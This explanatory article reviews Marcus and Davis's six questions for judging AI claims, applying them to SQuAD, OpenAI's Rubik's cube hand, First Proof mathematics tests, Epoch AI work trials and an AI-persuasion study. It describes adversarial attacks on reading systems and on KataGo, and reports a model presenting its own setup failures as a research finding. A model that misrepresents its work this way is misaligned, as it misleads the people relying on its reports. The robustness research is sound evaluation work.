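# Marcus and Davis's six questions for judging claimed AI breakthroughs

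## The six questions and what prompted them

Marcus and Davis's six questions are a checklist for people who read news about artificial intelligence (AI). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, published them in September 2019 in their book *Rebooting AI*. When a success is reported, a reader can ask what the system did, how general the result is, whether outsiders can try the system, which humans it beat, how far the result leads toward "genuine AI", and how robust the system is. Answering these questions sometimes takes a lot of research.

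Marcus and Davis both made their careers at New York University. Marcus was a professor of psychology and neural science there. He also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and later Robust.AI, a robotics company. Davis works on commonsense reasoning, which aims to give programs the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing, such as that a waiter should not hand a guest a broken glass. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, they gave two reasons for writing the book. They wanted to tell readers which of AI's accomplishments were real and which were stunts or hype, and to persuade researchers that deep learning would never reach human-level intelligence by itself. Deep learning, the dominant method, trains networks of many layers of simple units on large numbers of examples. The six questions mostly serve the first purpose, but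 question 5 relies heavily on the second.

### The complaint

The most accessible version of the list is Marcus's *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, an essay that Quartz adapted from the book in the month the book came out. Marcus describes a routine in which a technology company makes a small advance and issues a press release, and journalists report a revolution. His main example is a pair of 2018 headlines announcing that machines could now read better than people. Another is a Facebook program that took in a five-line summary of *The Lord of the Rings* and could then answer questions about where people and things, such as the Ring, had ended up. Slate ran a headline saying that Facebook thought it had found the secret to making bots less dumb, to which Marcus responds, "They didn't." He thinks such stories have together led the public to believe that AI is much closer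 to being solved than it is.

Two months later, in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, for the online magazine The Gradient, Marcus blamed scientists as well as reporters. The Economist had printed an interview with GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, and described the answers as unedited, although the journalist had picked each one from five candidates for coherence and humor. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson called the interview impressive on Twitter and then posted a correction, but people retweeted the original about 75 times as often. Another story credited a neural network with solving the three-body problem, which asks how three objects move under each other's gravity, 100 million times faster than conventional methods. The network only approximated the answer, and only for a simplified case with three equal masses and two degrees of freedom instead of the usual ten.

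Marcus argues that researchers gain from this too, since publicity helps with funding and even salaries. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said around 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. He also faults OpenAI's Greg Brockman for tweeting one judge's praise of an essay GPT-2 wrote for a competition, while leaving out judges who found it vague and badly argued.

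Marcus warns that overpromising could bring on another "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest like the one that began in 1974. Each overpromise helps the person who makes it, but the whole field suffers when investors lose patience. He had given the same warning in *Deep Learning* (2018), where he named driverless cars as the likely trigger. The questions are useful whether or not this forecast comes true.

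The book also explains why readers fall for these stories. Marcus and Davis call the distance between ambition and reality "the AI Chasm", in a passage quoted in Wolff's *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may solve them* (2020). On The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 25*, Marcus divided the chasm into three gaps. The gullibility gap is people's readiness to infer a mind from a few signs of intelligence. His usual example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that matched keywords and replied with a therapist's stock phrases, and that some users took for a real therapist. He used the term again in *Nonsense on Stilts* (2022) to criticize claims that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, comparing the mistake to seeing Mother Teresa in a cinnamon bun. The illusory progress gap appears when people mistake a solved piece of a problem for the whole, as when a speaker that turns off the lights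 on command seems to understand English. The robustness gap is the difference between a system that works most of the time and one that people can depend on. A car that fails one time in ten kills people, whereas a book recommender that fails three times in ten only wastes a little money.

On that last point, Marcus told Rutt that the best driverless cars needed human help about once every 10,000 miles, and compared this with human drivers' record of very roughly one death per hundred million miles. The two figures cannot show how much more dangerous the cars were, because most of the moments when a safety driver takes the wheel would not have ended in a fatal crash. They do support his narrower claim that a car needing help that often could not yet do without a driver.

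### The questions

Many of the headlines that Marcus and Davis had in mind rest on a test score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. It might consist of a thousand short passages, each with a question and an accepted answer, and a system's score would be the share of questions it gets right. Because every system faces the same items, researchers can rank systems and follow progress from year to year. A human baseline is the score of a particular group of people on the same test. A headline about a machine beating humans usually means that the machine scored above this baseline, which depends on whom the researchers recruited. If hurried volunteers average 82 on the test and careful readers average 95, a system that scores 88 beats the first baseline but not the second.

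The questions run as follows in the Quartz essay, with Marcus's own examples.

1. With the rhetoric stripped away, what did the system do? A "reading system" may really read, or it may only highlight relevant bits of text. The overstatement to look for is a name that promises more than the program does.

2. How general is the result? Generality is the range of tasks that the reported ability covers. A reading test may measure every aspect of reading or a tiny slice of it, and a system trained on fiction may or may not cope with the news. Here the writer has passed off a part as the whole.

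3. Is there a demo where readers can try their own examples? A demo in this sense gives outsiders access to the system, which a video or a page of sample outputs does not. Where there is none, Marcus advises readers to worry about how robust the results are. The developers may have shown only what worked.

4. If someone says the system is better than humans, which humans, and how much better? Marcus contrasts college professors, who read for a living, with bored workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, earning a penny a sentence. A victory over a weak baseline can look like a victory over humanity.

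5. How far does success at this task take us toward genuine AI? Marcus adds a choice between an academic exercise and something people could use in the real world. This one is for articles that treat any milestone as a step toward machines that can do everything.

6. How robust is the system? Robustness means that performance holds up when the data or the conditions change, without a great deal of retraining. Could a driverless car that learned by day also drive at night, or in snow, or past a detour sign that its map does not show? The fault to catch is a result that holds only under the conditions of the test, reported as if it held everywhere.

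The six questions match the gaps fairly well. Questions 1 and 3 address gullibility, questions 2 and 5 address illusory progress, and question 6 addresses the robustness gap. Question 4 doesn't correspond to any of the gaps.

Questions 2 and 6 overlap. Marcus's example for question 2, moving a reading system from fiction to news, changes the data but not the task, so it would fit equally well under question 6. Asking what has changed helps separate the two. The issue is generality if the task is new, and robustness if the task is the same but the circumstances are new. Even then, a claim of robustness needs to specify what the system is robust to. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) surveyed the research in *A.I. Robustness* and found that different branches of AI interpret the term differently.

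Question 5 has a different problem. A system can be useful in the real world without bringing genuine AI closer, a distinction Marcus and Davis make elsewhere. They told InfoQ that speech transcription and machine translation were impressive and important successes, but insisted that the method behind them would not lead to human-level AI.

In the November version in The Gradient, Marcus dropped the remark about real-world use, leaving question 5 without comment. He also changed several examples. For question 2 he now asks whether a driving system that works in Phoenix would work in Mumbai, and whether a system that can handle a Rubik's cube could open bottles, and he adds a question about how much retraining that would take. He had explained the choice of cities in an interview with the writer Martin Ford, which Wolff quotes, saying that Phoenix has good weather and a sparse population,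 while unpredictable events are far more common in Manhattan or Mumbai. The bottle example is the better test of generality, because opening a bottle is a different task, whereas driving in Mumbai is the same task under harder conditions. For question 6 he uses AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat champions at the board game Go. It played on the standard 19-by-19 board, and Marcus says it would need retraining for a rectangular one. A human player would find the new board odd but could play on it without retraining.

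The larger change is in who answers the questions. The Quartz essay is for readers, who have only what the company and the newspaper chose to reveal. In The Gradient, Marcus asks researchers to answer the same six questions themselves, in a section on limits in the discussion part of each paper. He complains that DeepMind included essentially no such discussion in its *Nature* papers on AlphaGo and the video game StarCraft, and invited readers to assume that the same techniques would carry over to other hard problems. His proposal is probably the most practical one in either essay, because the people who built a system know how often it failed and what they tried that did not work, and readers have no other way of finding out. Those people also have the most to lose by disclosing this, which is presumably why Marcus wanted the section to be a habit rather than a matter of conscience.

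### What "genuine AI" means in question 5

Marcus does not define "genuine AI" in either essay. The book comes closest, in a passage that Wolff reproduces, when it describes broad intelligence as the ability "to adapt flexibly to a world that is fundamentally open-ended". Go is the opposite, since its rules have not changed in 2,500 years. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) describes a similar goal, which it calls "robust artificial intelligence". Such a system would reliably apply what it knows to a wide range of problems and carry over what it learns in one setting to another, as one would expect of an ordinary adult. An ordinary adult would therefore meet the standard without being good at Go.

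Marcus and Davis doubted that deep learning alone would be enough because, as they told InfoQ, it works well when training data is immense and future cases resemble past ones. Outside those conditions it can fail in ways that surprise people. Marcus demonstrates this by training a simple kind of neural network on binary numbers, each paired with itself: 0010 with 0010, 1000 with 1000, 1010 with 1010. A person soon sees that the rule is to copy the input. The network learns to copy these numbers and new ones of the same sort, such as 1110, but when given 1111 it typically answers 1110. Every training example was an even number, which in binary ends in zero, so the network learned to put a zero in the last place instead of learning to copy the input.

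Their other worry was how deep-learning systems store facts. In *Insights for AI from the Human Mind* (2021), Marcus and Davis use President Kennedy's visit to Berlin as an example. An older, symbolic program stores "Kennedy visited Berlin" and "Berlin is part of Germany" as separate statements, and can easily conclude from them that Kennedy visited Germany. A deep-learning system holds only a rough approximation of such facts, spread over long lists of numbers, and they thought this would keep its reasoning unreliable. They wanted hybrid systems that combined learning from data with explicit reasoning and some built-in knowledge of time, space and causality.

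Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, saw the same weakness, writing in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that deep-learning systems shared the brittleness of every earlier kind of AI. Researchers disagreed much more about the remedy. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), had argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that seventy years of research showed that general methods that exploit more computing power work best in the end, and that building in human knowledge gets in their way. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples came from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, and that common sense is open-ended. The main question is whether a failure like the one with 1111 is a permanent feature of the method or something that more data and larger networks would fix, and a test on a toy network cannot settle it.

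The sociologist Harry Collins largely sympathized with the book but raised a different objection. In *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, Collins (2021) complains that "deep understanding", Marcus and Davis's phrase for what machines lack, is like motherhood and apple pie in that nobody could be against it, and that the book does not say enough about what it is. This matters for question 5, because it is hard to measure progress toward a goal that nobody has defined. Collins gives the example of Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small", where a reader needs common sense to tell what "it" refers to. Davis had helped to turn them into a test for machines, and in September 2020, a year after the book appeared, he told Collins that machines now got about 90 percent of them right. Collins put this down to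 ad hoc engineering, since people score close to 100 percent. Someone who agreed with Sutton could have taken the same result as a sign that the method was working but not yet finished.

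## What the system did, and whether outsiders can test it

Questions 1 and 3 work best as a single procedure. The reader first writes down what goes into the system and what comes out, separates the parts that learned from data from the parts that people or ordinary software supplied, and finds out who picked the results on show. A technical paper, if there is one, usually contains most of this information. Knowing how the system works helps the reader predict where it will fail, and the reader can then test those predictions with their own inputs if the developers allow it.

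### Taking a system apart

Marcus and Davis's own example is Talk to Books, a Google search tool that the futurist Ray Kurzweil announced in early 2018. Quartz, which published Marcus's six questions the following year, told readers that the tool would answer any question by reading thousands of books. Marcus and Davis examined this claim in "If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?", the chapter on language in *Rebooting AI*.

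The tool took a question and returned twenty sentences from a collection of 100,000 books. Google had converted every sentence in those books into a vector, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The tool converted the question in the same way and selected the sentences with the closest vectors. It only retrieved sentences that people had already written, and could not combine two facts or work out something that no author had spelled out.

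A tool like this should do well when a book contains a sentence worded much like the question, and get worse as the wording differs more. Marcus and Davis asked it, "Who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver?" Six of the twenty answers correctly named Judas, while nine concerned Micah the Ephraimite, a much more obscure biblical figure. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", Judas appeared in 10 percent of the answers. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", he appeared in none. The tool also failed to name the oldest Supreme Court justice in 1980, though a person could work that out in a couple of minutes from a list of justices.

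The claim was that the tool would answer *any* question, so a single failure is enough to refute it. However, three wordings of one question are not enough to estimate an error rate, and critics had chosen the questions.

In October 2019, OpenAI presented a video of a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. A standard program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which faces to turn, though many viewers concluded that a neural network had learned to solve the puzzle. Marcus pointed out in The Gradient that this algorithm dates from 1992 and involves no learning. Neural networks were used for the difficult task of turning the faces without dropping the cube. One network controlled the fingers, after long training by trial and reward in a simulator, and another estimated the cube's position from three cameras. In most of the experiments, sensors inside the cube also transmitted the angles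 of its faces by Bluetooth.

OpenAI tested each version of the controller ten times. Every trial started from a solved cube, which the hand had to scramble by following a fixed sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. The researchers reasoned that scrambling a cube is as hard for the hand as solving it, and that a solved cube is easier to set up correctly. The best version finished the sequence in two trials out of ten and got at least halfway in six. When it used only cameras, without the sensors, it got halfway twice and never finished. Two successes in ten trials give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 56 percent for the true success rate.

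Marcus called OpenAI's video and blog post somewhat misleading, and The Washington Post later printed a correction saying the research was about handling the cube, not solving the puzzle. But OpenAI had disclosed nearly everything Marcus complained about. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) named the algorithm, described the sensors, gave the success rates, and said the key problem was sensing and control, "*not* finding the solution sequence". OpenAI's blog post also named the algorithm and gave the 20 percent figure, so anyone who read past the title could have answered question 1. Last Week in AI's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* also cites these disclosures in OpenAI's defense, though it calls the video slickly produced.

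According to the blog post, the robot solved the cube 60 percent of the time, but in the paper this is the rate for cubes that need only 15 quarter turns. The 20 percent figure, which Marcus applied to fully scrambled cubes in general, is for cubes that need 26 quarter turns, and almost no cube needs that many. The rate for an ordinary scrambled cube was probably between the two.

### Videos, selected outputs and demos

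A video shows that something happened at least once. OpenAI's footage of the hand included an uncut recording of a full solve, but viewers can't tell from it whether the hand succeeds every time or only occasionally.

Selecting outputs can similarly make a system look better than it is. The Economist chose each answer in its GPT-2 interview from five candidates. Suppose that a model gives a sensible answer 30 percent of the time, and that its five attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of them is sensible is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, so a reader who believes the answers are unedited would think the model almost three times as reliable as it is. Even Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, tweeted that the interview made sense. Marcus says that after the selection came to light, he asked whether Sutskever stood by this and got no reply.

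With a demo, outsiders choose the inputs and see the failures too. Marcus and Davis wanted to test GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, this way, but OpenAI kept putting them off while giving journalists wide access. A colleague who had access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) reports the results. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, but the lawyer has a clean and stylish bathing suit. GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court.

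Printing a system's failures is also selective. Marcus and Davis acknowledged that their sample was small, and they linked to a complete list of their experiments, which The Economist did not give its readers. They also showed that GPT-3 got the juice problem right when they rephrased it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. Defenders could conclude that the model had the knowledge and failed only because of the wording. Marcus and Davis replied that a user has no way of knowing in advance which wording will work. Both points can be true, since a system may contain the right knowledge and still be unreliable.

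All four systems are now outdated, and their mistakes are not evidence about the models of 2026. Members of the public can now put the juice question to a leading company's model without needing a colleague's help. Outside testing is now difficult mostly for systems that companies use internally and announce before anyone else can try them.

### First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians give AI systems problems from their own unpublished research. Eleven mathematicians began it in February 2026 with ten lemmas, minor theorems used to prove larger ones. They had proved each lemma in about five pages or less, and they gave everyone about a week to try the problems before releasing their proofs. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explained in *First Proof* that AI systems had become so good at searching the literature that a test on published results could not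 easily distinguish solving a problem from finding its solution.

The organizers first tested public models themselves, without helping them or letting them retry. The models produced confident proofs for every problem, but only two were correct. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a nearly identical proof of one of them already existed. During the week, outside groups built systems in which several models checked each other's work, and those systems solved one more problem.

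The companies' in-house systems did much better. OpenAI's produced at least five proofs that were probably correct, and Google DeepMind's produced six. Together, these proofs covered eight different problems, compared with the public's three. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Howlett (2026) suggested that the gap might be due to better models, better software around the models, or undisclosed help from mathematicians.

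Both companies described what people had contributed. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that its model was still in training that week. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI admitted that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be. It at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right, but withdrew that judgment after outside mathematicians looked at the proof.

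Google's system, Aletheia, worked with less help. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, pasted in the problems unchanged and did not intervene while it generated proofs. But they ran two versions and used their own expertise to choose the preferred proof for each problem. One version solved four problems and the other five, so choosing between them raised the score to six. Two of the seven experts considered one of those six proofs incomplete. Neither version offered a solution to the remaining four problems. This is useful because a system that returns no solution saves mathematicians from having to read a wrong proof.

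For the second round, from March to June 2026, the organizers took over the testing. They accepted only public models, or software built on them, and ran each system for up to 24 hours with no human input. About thirty expert referees then graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. OpenAI was the only AI company to agree to these terms, and three academic teams also took part.

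*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reported that at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) put ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at four or five and the best academic system, ProofCouncil, at six or seven. The scores are ranges because some proofs fell on the border between minor and major revisions. ProofCouncil used the same ChatGPT model but could consult others, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. The organizers had already tried several public models on the ten problems, and none had solved any, so the scores may understate how well such systems do on ordinary lemmas.

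The referees' comments also help answer question 1, because they show that "solved" covered some very different achievements. On a problem about random processes, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar case. Several of the geometry solutions borrowed the author's phrasing and even his labels without citing him. Adapting a known proof is a useful skill, but most people would imagine something different on hearing that AI had solved an unpublished research problem.

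By the third round, in October 2026, public models had improved further. First Proof (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, now built partly on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, solved none. The organizers noted that Astra and ProofCouncil had each gained two problems since the previous round. With ten new problems, a gain of two could easily be luck, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate, because the scoring had also changed. Still, the permitted length of the human proofs had risen from about five pages to twelve since February, so there is little reason to think the problems had become easier.

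Scores from outside this procedure deserve less weight, even on the same problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) credits a system called Ansatz with passing all ten second-round problems. One pass was for a partial result, and the other nine relied on an AI verifier instead of First Proof's referees. The paper dates from October, four months after First Proof published the human solutions.

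### What a missing demo leaves unknown

A good objection to question 3 is that a missing demo is little reason to doubt a result that can be checked without one. A mathematician can check a proof without using the system that found it. In First Proof's first round, outsiders found fault with OpenAI's proof for problem 2 even though none of them could run the model. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step.

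This objection doesn't undermine Marcus's advice, which was about robustness, not whether the result was real. A correct proof doesn't show how many other problems the system failed on, which kinds of problems it can handle, what the attempts cost, or how much people steered it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator" in *FrontierMath Erdős*, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao.

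A demo is only one way for outsiders to learn how many attempts lie behind a system's successes. Hardly anyone could have tried OpenAI's robot hand at home, since it needed a special cage with cameras and a motion-capture system, but readers learned more about its reliability from the table of ten trials per version than they would have from an afternoon with the hand. First Proof's organizers tested the systems themselves and published the systems' logs. Later results can help too. Public models did well in October with no human input, which makes it less likely that secret help from mathematicians explains the companies' lead in February, though it cannot rule that out.

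The evidence a reader should ask for depends on the claim. If a company says its system has found a proof, the proof is enough. If it says the system can do research mathematics, or answer any question, readers need either a full count of successes and failures or the chance to choose the questions themselves.

Even with access, outsiders can't always test a system. Anyone who knew the story of Judas could see that Talk to Books had failed, but very few people can tell whether a ten-page proof about random processes is correct. First Proof needed two or three specialists to check each solution. Howlett also reports that some of the academic systems cost almost $1,000 to run on a single problem and still got it wrong. For the hardest tasks, outsiders may therefore need a research budget to run the test and an expert to check the answer.

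## How general and robust the result is, and which humans it beat

The January 2018 headlines about machines that read better than people came after Microsoft and Alibaba each announced a system that beat the human score on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. The test is public, so readers can check the claim in detail. Marcus mainly objected to the claim's generality, because he thought the test covered very little of what reading involves. The claim also has problems with robustness and with the choice of humans for comparison.

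### A test of highlighting

For *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), online workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the passage. For example, the answer to a question about what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity", from the phrase "falls under gravity" in the passage. A system only has to identify where the span starts and ends.

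The test has two scoring rules. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the system's answer. If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system highlights "monsoon trough", it gets zero for exact match and 67 out of 100 for F1.

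*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the human scores, and the systems' scores are from SQuAD's public leaderboard.

| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 82.30 | 91.22 |
| Microsoft, January 2018 | 82.65 | 88.49 |
| Alibaba, January 2018 | 82.44 | 88.61 |

The machines beat people by a third of a point or less on exact match and lost by more than two and a half points on F1. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), no system passed the human F1 score until September 2018. Exact match is also the harsher rule for people. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most human "errors" came from including or leaving out inessential words, as with the monsoon trough, rather than from real disagreement about the answer. The two systems were therefore slightly better than people at predicting exactly which words another worker would highlight.

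Marcus made up a story to show what the test left out. Chloe and Alexander go for a walk and see a dog and a tree. Alexander also sees a cat and points it out to Chloe, who goes to pet it. The Microsoft system could answer "Who went for a walk?", because the names are in the text. It could not answer "Did Chloe see the cat?" or "Was Chloe frightened by the cat?", although any child could. Marcus considers inferring what isn't said central to reading.

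A system that can only highlight words has no way to answer "yes", however much it understands. The example shows that SQuAD could not measure this kind of inference, which is enough to refute the headlines. It doesn't show how the systems would have done on a test that could. Marcus is also a little harsh when he calls SQuAD one of the easiest reading tests imaginable. When Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 of the questions, they found that about 14 percent required combining several sentences and 9 percent required some knowledge of the world.

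Current models write their own answers and easily answer questions like those about Chloe. Their weaknesses are harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, a professor who tests new models on his own work, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that Anthropic's latest model still did much worse than people at parts of many tasks, but that the gaps no longer involved simple errors or made-up facts.

### Distracting sentences and strange opponents

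Six months before the headlines, Jia and Liang (2017) had tested how robust SQuAD systems were. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* describes how they added a sentence to the end of each passage that resembled the question but did not change the answer. One passage said that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A leading system correctly answered Elway. When Jia and Liang added that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the system switched to Jeff Dean.

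A program produced most of these sentences. It swapped names, numbers and key words in the question for similar ones, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and invented answer into a statement. Online workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. For each question, the researchers tried up to five such sentences and kept the one that lowered the system's score most. The average F1 score of sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

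People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5. But picking the worst of five results exaggerates the drop, since at least one of five groups of readers will probably make a mistake even without a distraction. A fairer version of the test added one of the sentences at random. People then scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems averaged about 47, a loss of nearly 29. The systems had apparently learned to look for a sentence that shared words with the question. Jia and Liang did not test the Microsoft and Alibaba systems of January 2018, which came later, so their experiment gives reason to doubt that those systems were robust but doesn't show how robust they were.

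The distracting sentences tested robustness because they changed the passages but not the task. AlphaGo's trouble with rectangular boards is also a robustness problem, because the rules of Go stay the same. Asking whether Chloe was frightened, however, would be a new task.

Later Go programs largely overcame that limit. KataGo, released by the programmer David Wu in 2019, uses a single network trained on boards of many sizes, and it also accepts rectangular boards. But it had an unforeseen weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level. It won mainly by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. The winning program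 was not good at Go in general and lost to human amateurs.

People could learn the trick as well. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Researchers later retrained KataGo to resist the attack, but newly trained opponents beat it in other ways. Playing on any board and withstanding a hostile opponent are different kinds of robustness, and a program can have one without the other. Withstanding hostile opponents hardly matters for a Go program, but it matters a great deal for a spam filter or a bank's fraud detector, because spammers and fraudsters are looking for such a trick.

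### Who the humans were

The human score that Microsoft and Alibaba beat came from online workers who each answered some of the questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to every test question, then treated the second as the human attempt and the others as the reference answers. They paid workers $9 an hour and recommended a pace of five questions every two minutes, or 24 seconds and six cents per question. The pay is better than Marcus's figure of a penny a sentence, but the pace is still far from how a careful reader works.

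The scoring probably also favored the machines slightly. A system's answer could match any of the reference answers, but one of those served as the human's answer and could match only the others. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, a harder version of the test, acknowledged that scoring a single person's answers had probably underestimated human accuracy. For the new version, the researchers suggested that people spend a minute on each question, collected almost five answers per question, and took a majority vote.

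Other measurements of human performance gave different scores. *NewsQA* (2016) reported a human F1 score of 80.7 on SQuAD using a different method, and Jia and Liang's workers reached 92.6 by majority vote on a sample of the questions. The machines led by only a third of a point on exact match, which could also be luck. If a system answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.823 and roughly 10,000 questions in the test set, the margin is about three quarters of a percentage point either way. Comparing humans and machines question by question would narrow the margin somewhat, but not enough to make a lead of 0.14 or 0.35 points convincing.

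Still, the weak human baseline mostly affected the date when systems appeared to beat people. Systems passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019, ten months after the first results on it, and by 2020 the best system had an F1 score of 95.4 on the original test. A reader who dismissed the 2018 claim because of its baseline would have been right about the headline, but would have had to change their mind about the test within a year or so.

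For any other claim about beating humans, a reader should find out who the people were, whether they were experts at the task, what reason they had to try hard, how long they had, and whether they could use the same tools as the machine. The number of people affects the margin of error, since a baseline from four people may mostly reflect who those four were, even if each answered a thousand questions. The gap between the human and machine scores should be larger than their combined uncertainty. A competition can supply much of this information, as when researchers rank an AI system among the contestants at a mathematical Olympiad.

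Researchers often leave these details out. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to compare people and AI reliably. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. Developers who have no human baseline must explain why.

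### Employees, contractors and freelancers

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks drawn from its own work, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

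They warn that this does not mean the models are 65 percent of the way to replacing anyone, since the requirements the models missed may be the hardest ones. In one small experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, a mistake that would require an employee to redo the report.

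Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analyzed a data center. A journalist could accurately report either that AI had matched a human professional or that it had failed every task.

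The employee standard describes acceptable work and is not a baseline score that particular people earned. Employees may well miss some of the requirements on a first draft. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually managed it in one try. If Epoch removes tasks as models master them, the models' failures on the remaining tasks are less surprising. The results are good evidence that these models cannot yet take over certain jobs at Epoch, but weaker evidence about how they compare with the average researcher.

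Other comparisons with professionals give very different results. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 had already reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. On the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI's work on whole freelance projects with a paid professional's. The best model matched or beat the professional on only 15.8 percent of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These tests used different models, which explains part of the difference. The rest presumably comes from the tasks, since finishing an entire architecture or animation project is harder than completing one well-specified piece.

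### When the humans are experts

Marcus's suspicion about bored workers does not apply to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In that study, people and AI systems tried to change strangers' minds about British policy questions in a typed conversation. The strangers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

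The AI systems' strongest opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions and eleven continental champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid £30 an hour to prepare for about eight hours on average, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more (95 percent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). Random online workers moved opinions by only 4.7 points. The AI systems beat both groups, but the size of the gap depended substantially on which humans they were compared with.

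The researchers then brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practice against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The coached debaters made 54 percent more checkable claims in each conversation, but their one-point improvement was small enough to be chance.

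Speed mattered more than skill. The debaters typically took a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers forced the AI to write short messages at human speed, it tied with the coached debaters, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it can make, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Whether the claims were true made little difference to how well they worked.

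The full-speed result matters for uses such as texting voters, because a campaign has no reason to slow its AI down. Some readers may feel that only the slowed-down contest was fair, but its result does not support the claim that AI argues better than people, line for line.

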